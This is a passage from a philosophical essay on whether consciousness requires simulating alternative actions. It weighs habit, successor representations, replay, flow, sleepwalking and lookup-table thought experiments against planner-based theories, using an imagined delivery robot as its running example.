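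Later researchers changed the task to block such shortcuts. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the transitions sometimes reverse, so that A starts leading mostly to the blue screen. A win on the pink screen then no longer always favours the same next choice, and the shortcuts used by the two players above fail. A more elaborate policy could in principle still succeed by tracking which screen is better and which way the transitions currently go, and learning the right action for each of the four combinations.

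Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2018 how a policy like this can arise. They trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on many rounds of a two-step task and then fixed its weights. Its internal activity still carried information from trial to trial, so this compiled policy could adapt to changing rewards without retraining, and its choices matched the planner's pattern. Those choices don't show whether the network simulates the two screens internally, as the Sokoban network does with its paths, or only updates a belief and responds to it.

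People may make a similar transition. Akam and colleagues mention evidence that apparently planned choices in the original task become automatic with extended practice, and suggest that strategies like these could be part of the reason.

### Stored predictions of where actions lead

A system can also store predictions about the future and leave only the scoring for the moment of choice. The successor representation is a table of how often the system expects to visit each later state if it starts from a given state and behaves as usual, with distant visits counting for less. The value of a state is then

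$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

M(s,s′) is the expected number of visits to state s′ after starting in s, and R(s′) is the reward there. If a reward changes, the system only has to multiply the old table M by the new rewards, but M becomes wrong when the connections between states change.

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) used this difference to test people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the design. A participant might learn that picture A leads to B and then to C, which pays $10, while X leads to Y and then to Z, which pays $1. The participant then sees only the later parts of the sequences, with one of two changes, and chooses between A and X.

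In the first case the rewards swap, so C pays $1 and Z pays $10. The table still correctly predicts that A leads to C, so A's value falls to $1 and the participant should switch to X. In the second case the paths swap, so B leads to Z and Y leads to C. The participant hasn't started from A since the change, so the table still predicts C after A and gives A a value of $10. A planner would step through the new path from A to B to Z, so it would switch in this case as well as the first. A habit learner with one stored value for each starting picture would not switch in either case.

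In two experiments, Momennejad and colleagues found evidence that people adjust to changed rewards more readily than to changed paths. They describe the successor representation as a subtler, more cognitive kind of habit. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that ordinary trial-and-error learning can produce choices that look planned if it uses this representation.

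A successor representation would pass Adams and Dickinson's test, because the experimenters changed the value of the food but not what the lever did. Devaluation is therefore poor evidence for simulation. The successor representation has another limit, because it assumes that the agent will behave as usual. If a robot has always driven straight through the market square, its table has almost no visits to the fountain on one side. If a valuable parcel is then placed at the fountain, the robot will still assign little value to heading for the square, although a planner with the same map would go to the fountain at once.

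On the encoded reading, a system with this table is clearly counterfactually deep, because anyone can read from the table where each option leads. The occurrent reading is harder to apply. The system compares predicted futures for at least two options as it chooses, which a system with learned action values does not do, but it looks those futures up without simulating the events.

### Replay before the choice

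Simulation can also affect choices made later. In Dyna, a design proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 1990, a system acts on stored values alone. Between actions, it replays past situations, uses a model to simulate what would follow and updates the stored values as if the simulated events had been real. Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, looked for this process in people.

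Their participants first learned that option A led to one screen and option B to another. They then chose only between A and B, and preferred A because it paid 2 cents and B paid 1. Next they made choices only on the later screens, and found that the one after B paid up to 25 cents while the one after A paid at most 2. Finally they chose between A and B again. They had never gone from B to the large reward in a single trial, so a habit learner would have continued to prefer A.

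The proportion of choices for B rose from 12 percent to 56 percent. In another group, who counted high-pitched tones while learning about the later screens, it rose only to 41 percent. When participants who had been counting tones rested for three minutes with piano music before the final choices, they chose B 54 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those who went straight on. The rest gave them no new information, but it apparently made their choices more far-sighted.

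Counting tones during the final choices had no detectable effect, though it should have interfered if people had been simulating the second screen at that point. The evidence favoured no effect over some effect by about four to one in one experiment and five to one in another. Response times also fit the replay account, because people who changed their preference more didn't take longer to choose.

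In the final choices, only the first step earned a reward, so a planner that understood the rules would have gone back to A. Switching to B makes more sense if replay had raised B's stored value and people were just acting on it. Some participants may have misunderstood the rules, but distraction still made no difference when participants were explicitly told that the second screen wouldn't count. Gershman and colleagues don't regard their results as decisive proof of Dyna, since other combinations of habit and planning could probably produce them.

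Whether the two robots behave differently depends on when the notice arrives. If the bridge closes in the evening, the policy robot's engineers could have the planner simulate the town overnight with the bridge closed and retrain the network on the results, so both robots would take the detour in the morning. If the notice arrived a minute before departure, only the planning robot would take the detour. A devaluation test with a day between the change and the choice therefore can't distinguish planning from replay.

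### The difficulty of producing habits in people

The classic effect of long training has also been hard to reproduce in humans. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that overtraining made adults less sensitive to devaluation. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extending people's training failed to produce habits. Eva Pool and colleagues then ran a preregistered study across four laboratories, published in 2022, and found no overall effect of the amount of training. Exploratory analyses gave hints that longer training made calmer participants more habitual, while anxious ones were already habitual after moderate training.

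People have habits, so these tests may fail to detect them. Participants who have just heard that one snack no longer counts have plenty of time to think and good reason to suspect that the experimenter is looking for a change. In 2019, Robert Hardwick and colleagues addressed this by limiting the time available. Their participants practised matching symbols to keys for four days, then some of the matches changed. They learned the new matches easily and used them correctly when they had time, but they often pressed the old key when they had to respond within roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds.

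So a habit can be present without showing in behaviour if a slower process corrects it first. Someone who passes a devaluation test may have both a compiled response and the ability to override it, like the planning robot that drives by a copied network on ordinary days. Response time can reveal which of the two is in control, even when the answer doesn't.

A fast, fluent action isn't necessarily a habit, however, because it can still depend on whether the animal wants the result. In one experiment, rats practised a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days. Both groups were equally goal-directed on an overall measure of whether they performed the sequence after devaluation. They differed only in how long they took to start and finish it.

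### From passing a test to simulating alternatives

Each mechanism produces a different pattern of results across the tests. The middle two columns of this table apply to a system that has learned about the change but hasn't yet tried its first action again.

| What the system uses to choose | A reward changes | A path changes | Two-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh simulation | Adjusts | Adjusts | Planner's pattern |
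| Stored action values | Doesn't adjust | Doesn't adjust | Habit learner's pattern |
| Successor representation | Adjusts | Doesn't adjust | Planner's pattern |
| Stored values revised by replay | Adjusts, given time | Adjusts, given time | Planner's pattern, given time between trials |
| Recurrent network with fixed weights | Adjusts if training covered such changes | Adjusts if training covered such changes | Planner's pattern, after suitable training |

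In a review of this research, Dolan and Dayan describe reflective control as depending on more or less explicit consideration of future actions and their outcomes, a process close to the occurrent reading. But the tests measure flexibility, meaning how well behaviour adjusts when goals or contingencies change, and a lookup table can produce that flexibility in several ways.

Passing these tests is better evidence for the capacity and encoded readings. A system that responds sensibly to a change it has never met must either contain information about what its actions lead to or be able to work it out. The theorem about world models supports a related conclusion for policies that succeed at enough different goals. Deciding between the two readings requires a harder test, such as a changed path with no time for replay, which a planner can handle but a fixed table of predictions can't. The behavioural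 reading doesn't require inferring anything about what is inside the system, because it concerns only the system's choices.

Evidence for the occurrent reading has to come from the moment of choice. One source is interference. An earlier experiment by Gershman's group found that a distracting second task made people act more like habit learners in the two-step task, as expected if they normally simulate while choosing. But the player that only tracks which screen is better also needs working memory, so distraction would probably hurt it too. Slow responses are similarly ambiguous, because hesitation can come from planning or from conflict between two stored responses.

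Brain activity provides more specific evidence. Neuroscientists scanned 20 people during a version of the task in which the first choice led to pictures of either body parts or scenes, which activate different areas of the brain. On some trials, grey boxes replaced the pictures, so participants had to generate any picture-related activity themselves. People whose choices looked more planned showed more activity for the kind of picture they were about to reach, relative to the kind they had rejected. This is good evidence that planners anticipate the future they choose. As with the chess network that represented the winning line, it doesn't show that they also simulated the alternative. The measure would tend to hide that simulation because it subtracts activity for the rejected option.

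### Agency in reinforcement learners

Heyes and Dickinson proposed their criteria for animals. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), the philosopher Patrick Butlin considers artificial systems and argues that agency comes in several forms. Systems that learn from reward already meet plausible conditions for a minimal form, because they interact with an environment and learn to act in ways that achieve a goal. He thinks we could reasonably say that systems that also search forward through a model of their environment can act for reasons.

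On this view, the Sokoban agents qualify as minimal agents, and AlphaZero can act for reasons when it searches. It isn't obvious that the policy robot has its own goal of delivering parcels, even in the minimal sense, because its training rewarded it for matching the planner's turns whether or not a parcel arrived. The case for such a goal would be stronger if a robot with an identical network had been trained by reward for successful deliveries.

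Natural selection settled what rats find rewarding, yet few people would conclude that rats don't act. So the fact that engineers chose the robot's reward doesn't by itself show that the goal belongs to them. A more serious objection is that a rat has something at stake, because it dies if it doesn't eat, while the robot loses nothing when a parcel is late. Philosophers who think only systems that maintain themselves can be agents would therefore reject even the minimal claim, however well the robot did in a devaluation test.

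Requiring forward search raises a different problem. A robot with a successor representation doesn't search, but it turns right because it predicts that a right turn leads to the square and because the parcel is there. If the parcel moves, the robot stops turning right. It seems to be acting for a reason, although it made the prediction long ago. Butlin's condition is only about what search makes possible, so he could accept this case. But the test would then be whether predicted outcomes control the choice, and a system could pass it without simulating anything as it acts.

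## Consciousness during habitual and skilled action

A commuter who drives the same road home every evening resembles the policy robot. She turns at each junction without comparing routes, and on the day her family moves house she may well set off for the old address. But she is awake, sees the road and feels the wheel. If she is conscious without simulating any alternative actions, consciousness can't depend on such simulation.

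The objection is that people act from habit for long stretches without simulating alternatives, yet stay conscious while they do so. This challenges the necessity premise, that only counterfactually deep systems are conscious, if depth is read as occurrent, meaning that the system must be simulating alternatives at the time. Defenders can reply that depth is a standing capacity, or that a commuter driving out of habit is planning something else. They can also argue that depth determines what she is conscious of, not whether she is conscious, or that her awareness of driving does fade.

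### How much of life runs on habit

In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in the UK and Australia to report what they were doing six times a day for a week. By the participants' own ratings, habit started 65 percent of the behaviours and helped to carry out 88 percent, and 76 percent matched what people intended. A University of Surrey press release, *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), adds that 46 percent were both started by habit and in line with conscious intentions. That leaves about 19 percent that habit started and the person didn't intend, far less than the headline suggests.

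Starting an action and carrying it out need not both be habitual. Someone may decide to make tea and then make it entirely from habit. The two figures imply that at least 23 percent of the behaviours were carried out from habit but not started from habit.

The survey is good evidence that habit is common, but weaker evidence that people simulate nothing while acting habitually. Participants rated how habitual their behaviour felt, and the simulated rat that walked to devalued food was still scoring its other plans. A review, *What is habit and how can it be used* (2024), notes that some researchers doubt whether complex behaviours ever become fully automatic. The survey also gives little support to the second premise. Everyone who answered was conscious, but *Dynamic representations of theory testing in physical activity using ecological momentary assessment* points out that a question can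 interrupt the automatic behaviour it asks about, so a person may become aware of stirring the tea only when the phone buzzes.

### A planner in reserve

The commuter is not a problem for the capacity reading. She isn't comparing routes, but a "bridge closed" sign would make her start comparing them.

Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Forgetting ourselves in flow*, apply a similar idea to flow, which is a harder case. Flow is complete absorption in a demanding activity that one is good at, such as surfing or playing a concerto. People in flow report that they stop planning. One dancer said, "I do not need to think a few steps ahead". Yet they describe the experience as intensely focused, so it would be odd to call them less conscious than someone waiting in line.

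Parvizi-Wayne, Friston and colleagues explain flow through precision, the confidence the brain places in its beliefs. Long training makes a violinist sure of what each movement will do and what she should hear. She has little left to find out, so the information-seeking part of expected free energy hardly affects her choices. A slightly wrong note needs correcting at once, so she gives nearly all her attention to what she is hearing and feeling. Because the situation keeps changing, she also gains little from planning far ahead, so her planning horizon shrinks towards the present.

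On this account, the violinist loses awareness of herself as an object, the kind of awareness people have when, for example, they picture themselves on a beach next summer. Her bodily sense of playing remains and becomes more prominent. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues attribute the loss to what she can do at that moment, not to her general capacity to think about the past and future, which they say is intact.

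Flow is awkward for Friston's suggestion that the level of consciousness follows the thickness of our models. He asked readers to imagine an unconscious person who responds to stimulation, and argued that the person's only responses would be reflexes that reduce surprise in the here and now. But flow also brings the violinist's planning close to the here and now. If her level of consciousness depended on how far ahead she is currently planning, it should fall sharply when she plays her best. The suggestion fits flow much better if thickness means how far ahead her model could reach.

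The capacity reply has an odd consequence. Suppose a neuroscientist could switch off the commuter's ability to simulate for five seconds on an empty stretch of road, without disturbing anything else in her brain. She would go on seeing and steering as before. But the capacity reply and the necessity premise together imply that she would be unconscious for those five seconds, although every process that was running before would still be running. A defender could accept this, or could say that the capacity is only a sign of some other process that makes her conscious. The second answer gives up the claim that depth itself matters for consciousness.

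### Habits during seizures and sleepwalking

Some epileptic seizures resemble this imaginary experiment. During an automatism, a person continues fairly complex behaviour but doesn't respond normally and usually remembers nothing afterwards. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described a piano student who would pause as an attack began and then keep playing with considerable skill. Another of his patients kept driving during attacks and sometimes discovered later that he had gone through red lights.

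These cases suggest that people who lose consciousness can still act on habit but lose the ability to plan, as the capacity reply predicts. However, stopping at a red light is also a habit for most drivers, so the seizure must have disrupted more than planning. It may have affected vision or attention, and either could explain the loss of awareness.

Sleepwalkers can do even more. In 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, drove about 23 kilometres to his in-laws' home and attacked them, killing his mother-in-law. A jury accepted that he had been sleepwalking. In 2000 Claudio Bassetti and colleagues published a brain scan taken during a sleepwalking episode. Large frontal and parietal areas were less active than in people who are awake. They scanned only one patient, but the pattern fits the idea that the areas most involved in planning stay asleep while others control the body.

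Whether sleepwalkers are unconscious is less certain. In a 2009 study by Delphine Oudiette and colleagues, most patients interviewed could remember at least one dreamlike experience associated with an episode. A person who wakes with no memory may have had experiences and forgotten them. The same doubt applies to Penfield's patients, so automatisms are better evidence of reduced awareness than of no awareness.

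Children with hydranencephaly, who are born with almost no cerebral cortex, provide evidence against the capacity reply. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, draws on the neuroscientist Björn Merker's observations that these children smile, laugh, cry and prefer some situations to others. They can also have absence seizures, and their parents readily notice when a child has "gone" and when the child is back. These brief absences would be hard to recognise if the child were not ordinarily present.

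Solms concludes that consciousness begins in the upper brainstem, where small injuries can cause coma, and that the cortex only stabilises it. If he is right, a child may be conscious with very little ability to simulate alternatives. Such children can't describe their experience, so the evidence that they are conscious comes from their expressions and responses. Someone who thinks consciousness requires simulating alternatives could reply that the brainstem supports a simple kind of simulation, but they would need independent evidence of it. Inferring the simulation from the children's consciousness would assume the view they are defending.

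### Regulating the body asleep and awake

*Being a beast machine* (Seth and Tsakiris, 2018) traces the feeling of having a body to "instrumental interoceptive inference", in which the nervous system predicts how sensations from inside the body will change if it adjusts things like heart rate. But the nervous system also anticipates the body's needs and makes such adjustments in dreamless sleep, when people apparently feel nothing, which is a problem for the theory.

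*From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (*Adaptive Behavior*, 2026) proposes that this inference can be conscious or unconscious. In the conscious kind, the nervous system might also adjust how much weight it gives to unexpected bodily signals, in real time and according to the context. It might also have a model of itself that is temporally and counterfactually deep, which would allow simple behaviour aimed at the future.

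The proposal is about how a creature regulates its body, so the commuter can have both ingredients, real-time weighting and a deep self-model, while her hands steer from habit. If a lorry swerves, she feels her heart pound and knows what could have happened. Acting from habit therefore doesn't necessarily fall on the unconscious side of the paper's contrast between conscious regulation and rigid, unconscious regulation. The weighting is a process, but a deep self-model could be in use or just available, and the proposal doesn't specify which.

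### Planning lunch over coffee

The commuter may also be planning something other than her route. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues give the example of someone who decides what to have for lunch while reaching for a coffee cup. The reach needs no deliberation, so the person has plenty of attention left for the decision. On the occurrent reading, this person is counterfactually deep, even though the alternatives concern lunch rather than the reach.

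The default mode network, a group of brain areas, might seem to offer evidence for this. *Dark control* reports that many researchers think the network estimates past, hypothetical and future events. *Default Mode Contributions to Automated Information Processing* (Vatansever, Menon and Stamatakis, 2017) found that the network was more active and more strongly connected while people applied rules they had already learned. The study had 28 volunteers, according to BioTechniques' *How our brains run on autopilot*. So perhaps the network keeps estimating future events while people perform the task by habit.

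Vatansever and colleagues propose instead that the network helps run the automatic behaviour itself, by using memory to predict what a familiar situation requires. Their results can't show that the volunteers were planning something unrelated to the task. Technology Networks' *Brain's Autopilot Mapped* notes that the network's condition also correlated with levels of consciousness in earlier work, but the volunteers in this study were all healthy and awake.

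The reply also fails for flow. A violinist who starts thinking about lunch is likely to miss a note, and brain scans have shown lower default mode activity during flow. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues still allow for a little planning of the next movement. If that is enough for occurrent depth, the reply no longer depends on other levels, because the planning is about playing the violin.

### Experts at speed

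Fast chess seems to leave little room for even that much planning. In the 1980s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart asked Julio Kaplan, an International Master, to play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan was conscious, and the arithmetic occupied the part of his mind that might have been working through variations.

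The Dreyfus brothers tested only one player, but larger datasets also suggest that much of chess skill works quickly. In 2004 the psychologist Bruce Burns found that results in blitz games, which allow less than 5 percent of the usual time, accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in players' ratings. But in 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found that grandmasters made more and larger mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones, so extra time to think does help them.

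This evidence doesn't rule out that experts see alternatives when playing at speed. Five seconds is enough to consider a few moves, and Leela's network represents future moves in a single pass. A player may simulate a short line too quickly to notice or describe it. Such a simulation would satisfy the occurrent reading if it covered at least two options, but it would poorly explain the player's experience, because the player isn't aware of it.

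Dreyfus used examples like these in a dispute with the philosopher John McDowell that began in 2005. He argued that experts at their best respond directly to the situation, without concepts or reasons, and that thinking gets in the way. His best-known example was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who lost the ability to make easy throws to first base when he had time to think about them. McDowell agreed that experts needn't deliberate, but denied that their actions are therefore free of concepts. In his view, a player who throws to first base is carrying out an idea of what to do, even if he never has that idea as a separate thought.

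Neither philosopher thinks a skilled person has to compare alternatives while acting, so both positions support the objection's first premise. McDowell thinks an expert's rational abilities shape the action without any reflection. This may look like the capacity reply, but he means that those abilities are active in the throw, whereas the commuter's planner could be idle. His view is closer to saying that experts have compiled their understanding into the skill. If so, the encoded reading would describe experts better than the capacity reading does.

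### What a driver is conscious of

Another way to defend the theories is to treat them as accounts of what a person is conscious of. Whyte and colleagues' minimal theory already does this, since it says a belief only has to be able to inform a choice between plans to be conscious. The commuter is conscious of a cyclist because the cyclist could affect what she does next. She may be unaware of the pressure of her foot on the pedal because the belief about it is available only to the reflex that controls the foot. Something else, perhaps arousal from the brainstem, would explain why she is conscious at all.

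In *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*, Kanai, Chang and colleagues (2019) propose a different link between consciousness and internal models, in which the function of consciousness is to generate representations that can be detached from current sensory input. Such representations include a memory held for a few seconds, an imagined trip to the kitchen and the predicted result of waving a hand.

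Kanai and colleagues draw part of their evidence from learning. If a tone overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, people learn to blink at the tone whether or not they notice the connection. If there is a gap between the tone and the puff, they learn only when they become aware of the connection. Kanai and colleagues think the gap matters because the person has to keep the tone in mind after it has stopped.

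Patient DF shows a similar contrast. After brain damage, she couldn't report the angle of a slot, but she could turn a letter correctly to post it. When the lights went out and she had to wait a few seconds before moving, she failed. Later work has questioned whether the delay was responsible. If it was, awareness is needed to act on something no longer in view, but not to respond quickly to something in view. Habits usually respond to a cue that is present, so the proposal implies that much habitual action could be unconscious.

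Kanai and colleagues' account also explains why the commuter can experience the road without imagining a detour. On their account, the brain produces a picture of what is there with the same generative model it uses to imagine what isn't, and the picture is more detailed when the senses help shape it. But a picture of the actual road isn't counterfactual, so this explanation makes consciousness depend on having and using a generative model, whether or not it simulates alternatives.

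Other active inference theories have moved in the same direction. In *Consciousness in active inference*, Deane (2021) holds that experience comes from the system's estimate of how reliable its model of action is, at every level from the feel of tipping a watering can to the plant's growth over several weeks. On this view, choosing plans by expected free energy alone doesn't produce experience. A violinist in flow is highly confident in her model of action even when she compares no plans. In *A beautiful loop*, Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025) give three conditions for consciousness, none of which requires comparing one's possible actions: simulating a world model, competition between inferences to enter it, and sharing beliefs repeatedly throughout the system.

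These accounts avoid the objection but imply its conclusion. If a person can be conscious without comparing possible actions, the necessity premise is false on the occurrent reading. Deane's account still gives action models a central place, so it is the closest to a theory of depth that would survive the objection.

### Whether awareness fades

The last reply is that the commuter isn't really conscious of driving. Many drivers have arrived home with no memory of the last ten minutes. Solms describes consciousness as "felt uncertainty", which an organism needs when it has to choose in an unfamiliar situation. In a predictable situation, it can rely on automatic responses. Martinez-Saito, in *On-off synecdoche*, treats experience in general as intermittent, because the brain uses its simplified model of the self only when that model helps.

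In 2001 the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr reported that experienced golfers remembered less than beginners about particular putts they had just made, though they could say more about putting in general. When the experienced golfers used an oddly shaped putter, they remembered more about individual putts. This is consistent with the idea that practice draws attention away from the details and an unfamiliar tool brings it back. But Beilock and Carr measured memory, and the golfers may have been briefly aware of each movement without storing it.

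Brain activity often falls with practice too. In *Cortical changes during the learning of sequences of simultaneous finger presses*, 33 people practised finger sequences at home with their weaker hand for six weeks, while 30 others didn't. Weekly scans showed less activity for the practised sequences in parietal and premotor areas, but no detectable change in the primary areas for movement and touch.

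Lower activity in a brain area after practice could mean that the area is doing less or that it is working more efficiently. Jansma, van Raalten and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI Guided rTMS Evidence for Reduced Left Prefrontal Involvement after Task Practice*, tested this with magnetic pulses that interfere with the area underneath. They concluded that the left prefrontal cortex becomes less involved in a memory task after practice. This is consistent with people no longer planning or monitoring what they do.

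The pattern doesn't always hold, however. *Early motor skill acquisition in healthy older adults* reports that activity fell in frontal and visual areas but rose in secondary motor and associative ones among 43 participants who learned to vary their grip strength in a sequence. An earlier experiment on tracking a moving target found no change in prefrontal activity. *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy-based correlates of prefrontal cortical dynamics* suggests that this was because the participants had no competing movement to suppress. If so, prefrontal activity falls mainly in tasks where people must initially suppress a competing response.

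None of these experiments measured awareness. *Predictive Neuronal Adaptation as a Basis for Consciousness* proposes that consciousness of a skill changes as one learns it, but concedes that there is no well-defined measure of such consciousness. Flow also counts against a general rule that awareness fades as actions become automatic, since climbers and dancers report becoming more absorbed in their movements as this happens.

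Even if awareness of driving faded completely, that wouldn't be enough to answer the objection. The commuter who is unaware of driving is still conscious, and may be listening to the radio. A defender would have to add that listening involves comparing possible actions, or that the commuter could start comparing them. The fading of awareness would then explain why driving is missing from her experience, but one of the other replies would have to explain why she is still conscious.

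### An agent with nothing but habits

Unlike the policy robot, these drivers, dancers and chess players can stop and think when habit fails. An agent with only habits has no planner to use when something unexpected happens, and it cannot plan one task while doing another by habit. The nearest biological equivalent is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a Skinnerian creature, which repeats actions that brought rewards. Dennett contrasts it with the Popperian creature, which tests actions on an internal model before taking them. Kanai and colleagues place the origin of consciousness at the Popperian stage.

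The capacity reply therefore doesn't support the claim that the robot is conscious. Planning at another level supports it only if the robot's network compares possible futures within a single pass, as the Sokoban network does with its paths, and in that case the robot has more than habits. If awareness fades as behaviour becomes automatic, the case for the robot is weaker than the case for the commuter, because the robot does nothing but drive. Solms's view instead grounds consciousness in feeling and bodily need, but the robot has no body to keep alive.

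The contents reply is more promising. Suppose the engineers add a network that compresses each camera image and then reconstructs the street from the compressed version. The robot now generates a picture of its surroundings, though it never simulates a turn it hasn't taken. On Kanai and colleagues' account of perception, it is doing something like what the commuter does when she sees the road. They leave open whether even a simple image-generating network could be conscious. On what they call a strong version of their hypothesis, a machine that can generate representations detached from its present input is conscious. On a weaker version, such generation is only necessary for the tasks that depend on consciousness, which doesn't settle whether the robot is conscious.

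But this would make the robot conscious because of how it perceives, and its habits would still have no depth on the occurrent or capacity reading. The robot would be an exception to the necessity premise, as a child with hydranencephaly would be if Solms is right. Deane's account gives less reason to call the robot conscious, because the robot has no model of action whose reliability it could estimate.

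Patients with frontal lobe damage come a little closer to the robot's condition. In the 1980s the neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who used whatever objects he put in front of them. Given a second pair of glasses, a patient might put them on over the first. These patients were awake and could talk, which suggests that consciousness survives a serious loss of control over habit. They could still form some intentions, though, and no known patient has only habits and can describe what that is like. The commuter's drive home can't fill this gap because, unlike the robot, she has a planner and has only stopped using it.

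## Systems that behave alike but compute differently

No known person has only habits, but philosophers have imagined machines that act entirely from stored responses and still behave as a thinking person would. Such a machine is as counterfactually deep as a planner on the behavioural reading, while on the historical reading its depth depends on where the responses came from. The behavioural reading also has a problem with real systems, because almost anything behaves like a planner under some description.

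### Describing a system as if it planned

Deane points out that researchers have applied active inference to bacteria, plants, human cultures and natural selection. A plant can fit such an account without listing and scoring plans, as long as it behaves as if it did. This condition is easy to meet. Suppose the policy robot's network turns left at one junction with a probability of 0.9 and right with a probability of 0.1. We can assign the left turn an expected free energy of 0 and the right turn 2.2. At a precision of 1, a planner with those scores would make each turn as often as the network does. We can assign scores in the same way at every other junction. We can even describe a parked car as always carrying out the best plan, if we say that it strongly prefers to stay where it is.

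Friston and colleagues acknowledged the general point in their 2016 paper on the simulated rat, citing the complete class theorem. In their version, for any behaviour and any utility function (a measure of how good each outcome is), some prior belief makes the behaviour Bayes optimal, meaning the best choice for an agent with that belief. Statisticians usually state the theorem more narrowly, for decision rules that no other rule can improve on in one circumstance without doing worse in another. Active inference has more freedom to fit behaviour because it also treats an agent's preferences as prior beliefs.

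The problem remains even if everyone agrees on the policy robot's preferences, for example that it wants to deliver parcels on time. Driving up to a closed bridge is still the best choice for an agent that is certain the bridge is open, so the policy robot behaves just like a planning robot that disbelieves every closure notice. If "chooses as a planner would" means "chooses as some planner with some beliefs would", every system counts as deep and the term is useless. A meaningful test has to specify the planner's model and preferences before anyone sees how the system behaves.

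Instrumentalists about active inference can accept this result. They treat the model as a researcher's tool for summarising behaviour, much as physicists describe light as taking the quickest path through glass without supposing that it compares paths. Friston and colleagues find the theorem useful in practice because it means researchers can always characterise a patient by the prior beliefs that would make the patient's choices optimal. But an instrumentalist can't treat a good fit as evidence that the system is counterfactually deep, let alone conscious.

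Realists think that the quantities in the model correspond to something in the system, for example that a brain actually computes a score for each of several plans. This claim could turn out to be false, so it isn't trivial. Friston and colleagues accept that active inference probably makes no new predictions about behaviour, but say that their account of neurons does. One prediction, untested as far as they knew, is that a mildly unpleasant outcome should cause a brief rise in dopamine if it reduces uncertainty. A weaker realism, the view that a whole organism embodies a model of its surroundings, wouldn't help identify deep systems, because it applies to anything alive.

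### A table with every answer

The extreme case of amortization is a table that lists the right response to every situation, so the system only has to look it up. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a table for conversation. He wanted to refute a definition of intelligence, inspired by the Turing test, as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

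A person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagined a large team of programmers who record every string in which one side of the conversation makes sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences. It repeats this search after each new answer, so a longer test needs only a longer list.

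The machine meets the definition, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He doesn't require that processing to be humanlike, and would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but thought in a very different way.

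He extends the example to robots. If a robot's senses register the world in fine but discrete steps, as a digital camera does, it can have only a finite number of sensory histories in a given time, and programmers could in principle store a movement for each. A delivery robot of this kind would take the right detour when the bridge closed and stay in the depot when a customer cancelled. It would also use the ferry at high tide if its programmers had included ferries. Over any finite range of situations that the tester fixes in advance, it would satisfy the behavioural reading without predicting where a turn leads. Anyone who thinks this robot lacks depth has to give up the behavioural reading as a definition of depth, though behaviour could still be evidence of it.

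An obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Suppose a town has 100 locations and 200 streets, each of which may be open or closed. A complete table needs an entry for every combination of position, destination and closures, or 100 × 100 × 2^200 entries, which is about 1.6 × 10^64. That is over 100 trillion entries for every atom in the Earth. The planning robot handles the same cases by searching a map of the 200 streets.

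Block argues against a definition, which a single conceivable counterexample can refute. Theories of counterfactual depth are mainly about systems that can exist, so the objection that the table is impossibly large has more force there. A real robot that copes with every pattern of closures can't be using such a table, so it must use something more compact. But this needn't be a simulation, since a network trained on enough towns might produce the detour in one pass. Very flexible behaviour is therefore good evidence for the encoded reading and much weaker evidence for the occurrent one.

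### Planning by someone else

In his 2008 essay "GAZP vs. GLUT", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, asks how a giant lookup table (GLUT) could come to contain the right entries. He considers an imaginary table whose responses about consciousness match a person's. Its entries are far too improbable to have arisen by chance, so something must have worked them out. Working out what a person would say in every possible conversation would presumably involve running that person's mind, or something very like it. On this argument, the consciousness that explains the table's responses was in the process that filled the table.

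Block makes a similar point about thinking. If his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also emits intelligent replies that someone else came up with. Unlike the person at the other end of the radio, who hears each question, the programmers finish their work before the conversation begins.

Both arguments trace good responses back to earlier thought, and the policy robot's turns do come from a planner's simulations. The historical reading also claims that this origin gives the policy itself depth. Another of Block's examples counts against that claim. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so every move he makes comes from expert thought. On the historical reading, his play is therefore counterfactually deep. Block treats the same facts as a reason not to credit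 Jones with intelligence, because he only repeats the grandmasters' moves.

A road sign is a simpler case. Suppose traffic engineers simulate several layouts for a junction, compare the delays and put up a sign that says "left turn only". The sign links one situation to one action because the engineers simulated alternatives. Perhaps only systems that act can be deep, but the engineers could also build the rule into a small shuttle that always turns left there. Few people would call the shuttle deep, even though its rule came from simulating alternatives.

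A defender could exclude the shuttle and the policy robot by requiring a system to have done its own planning. But that requirement only determines which system gets credit for the planning, which is irrelevant to how a system chooses.

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, has no relevant history, but it walks home, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson held that it has no thoughts and means nothing by its words, because it has never had the contact with people and things that would give those words meaning.

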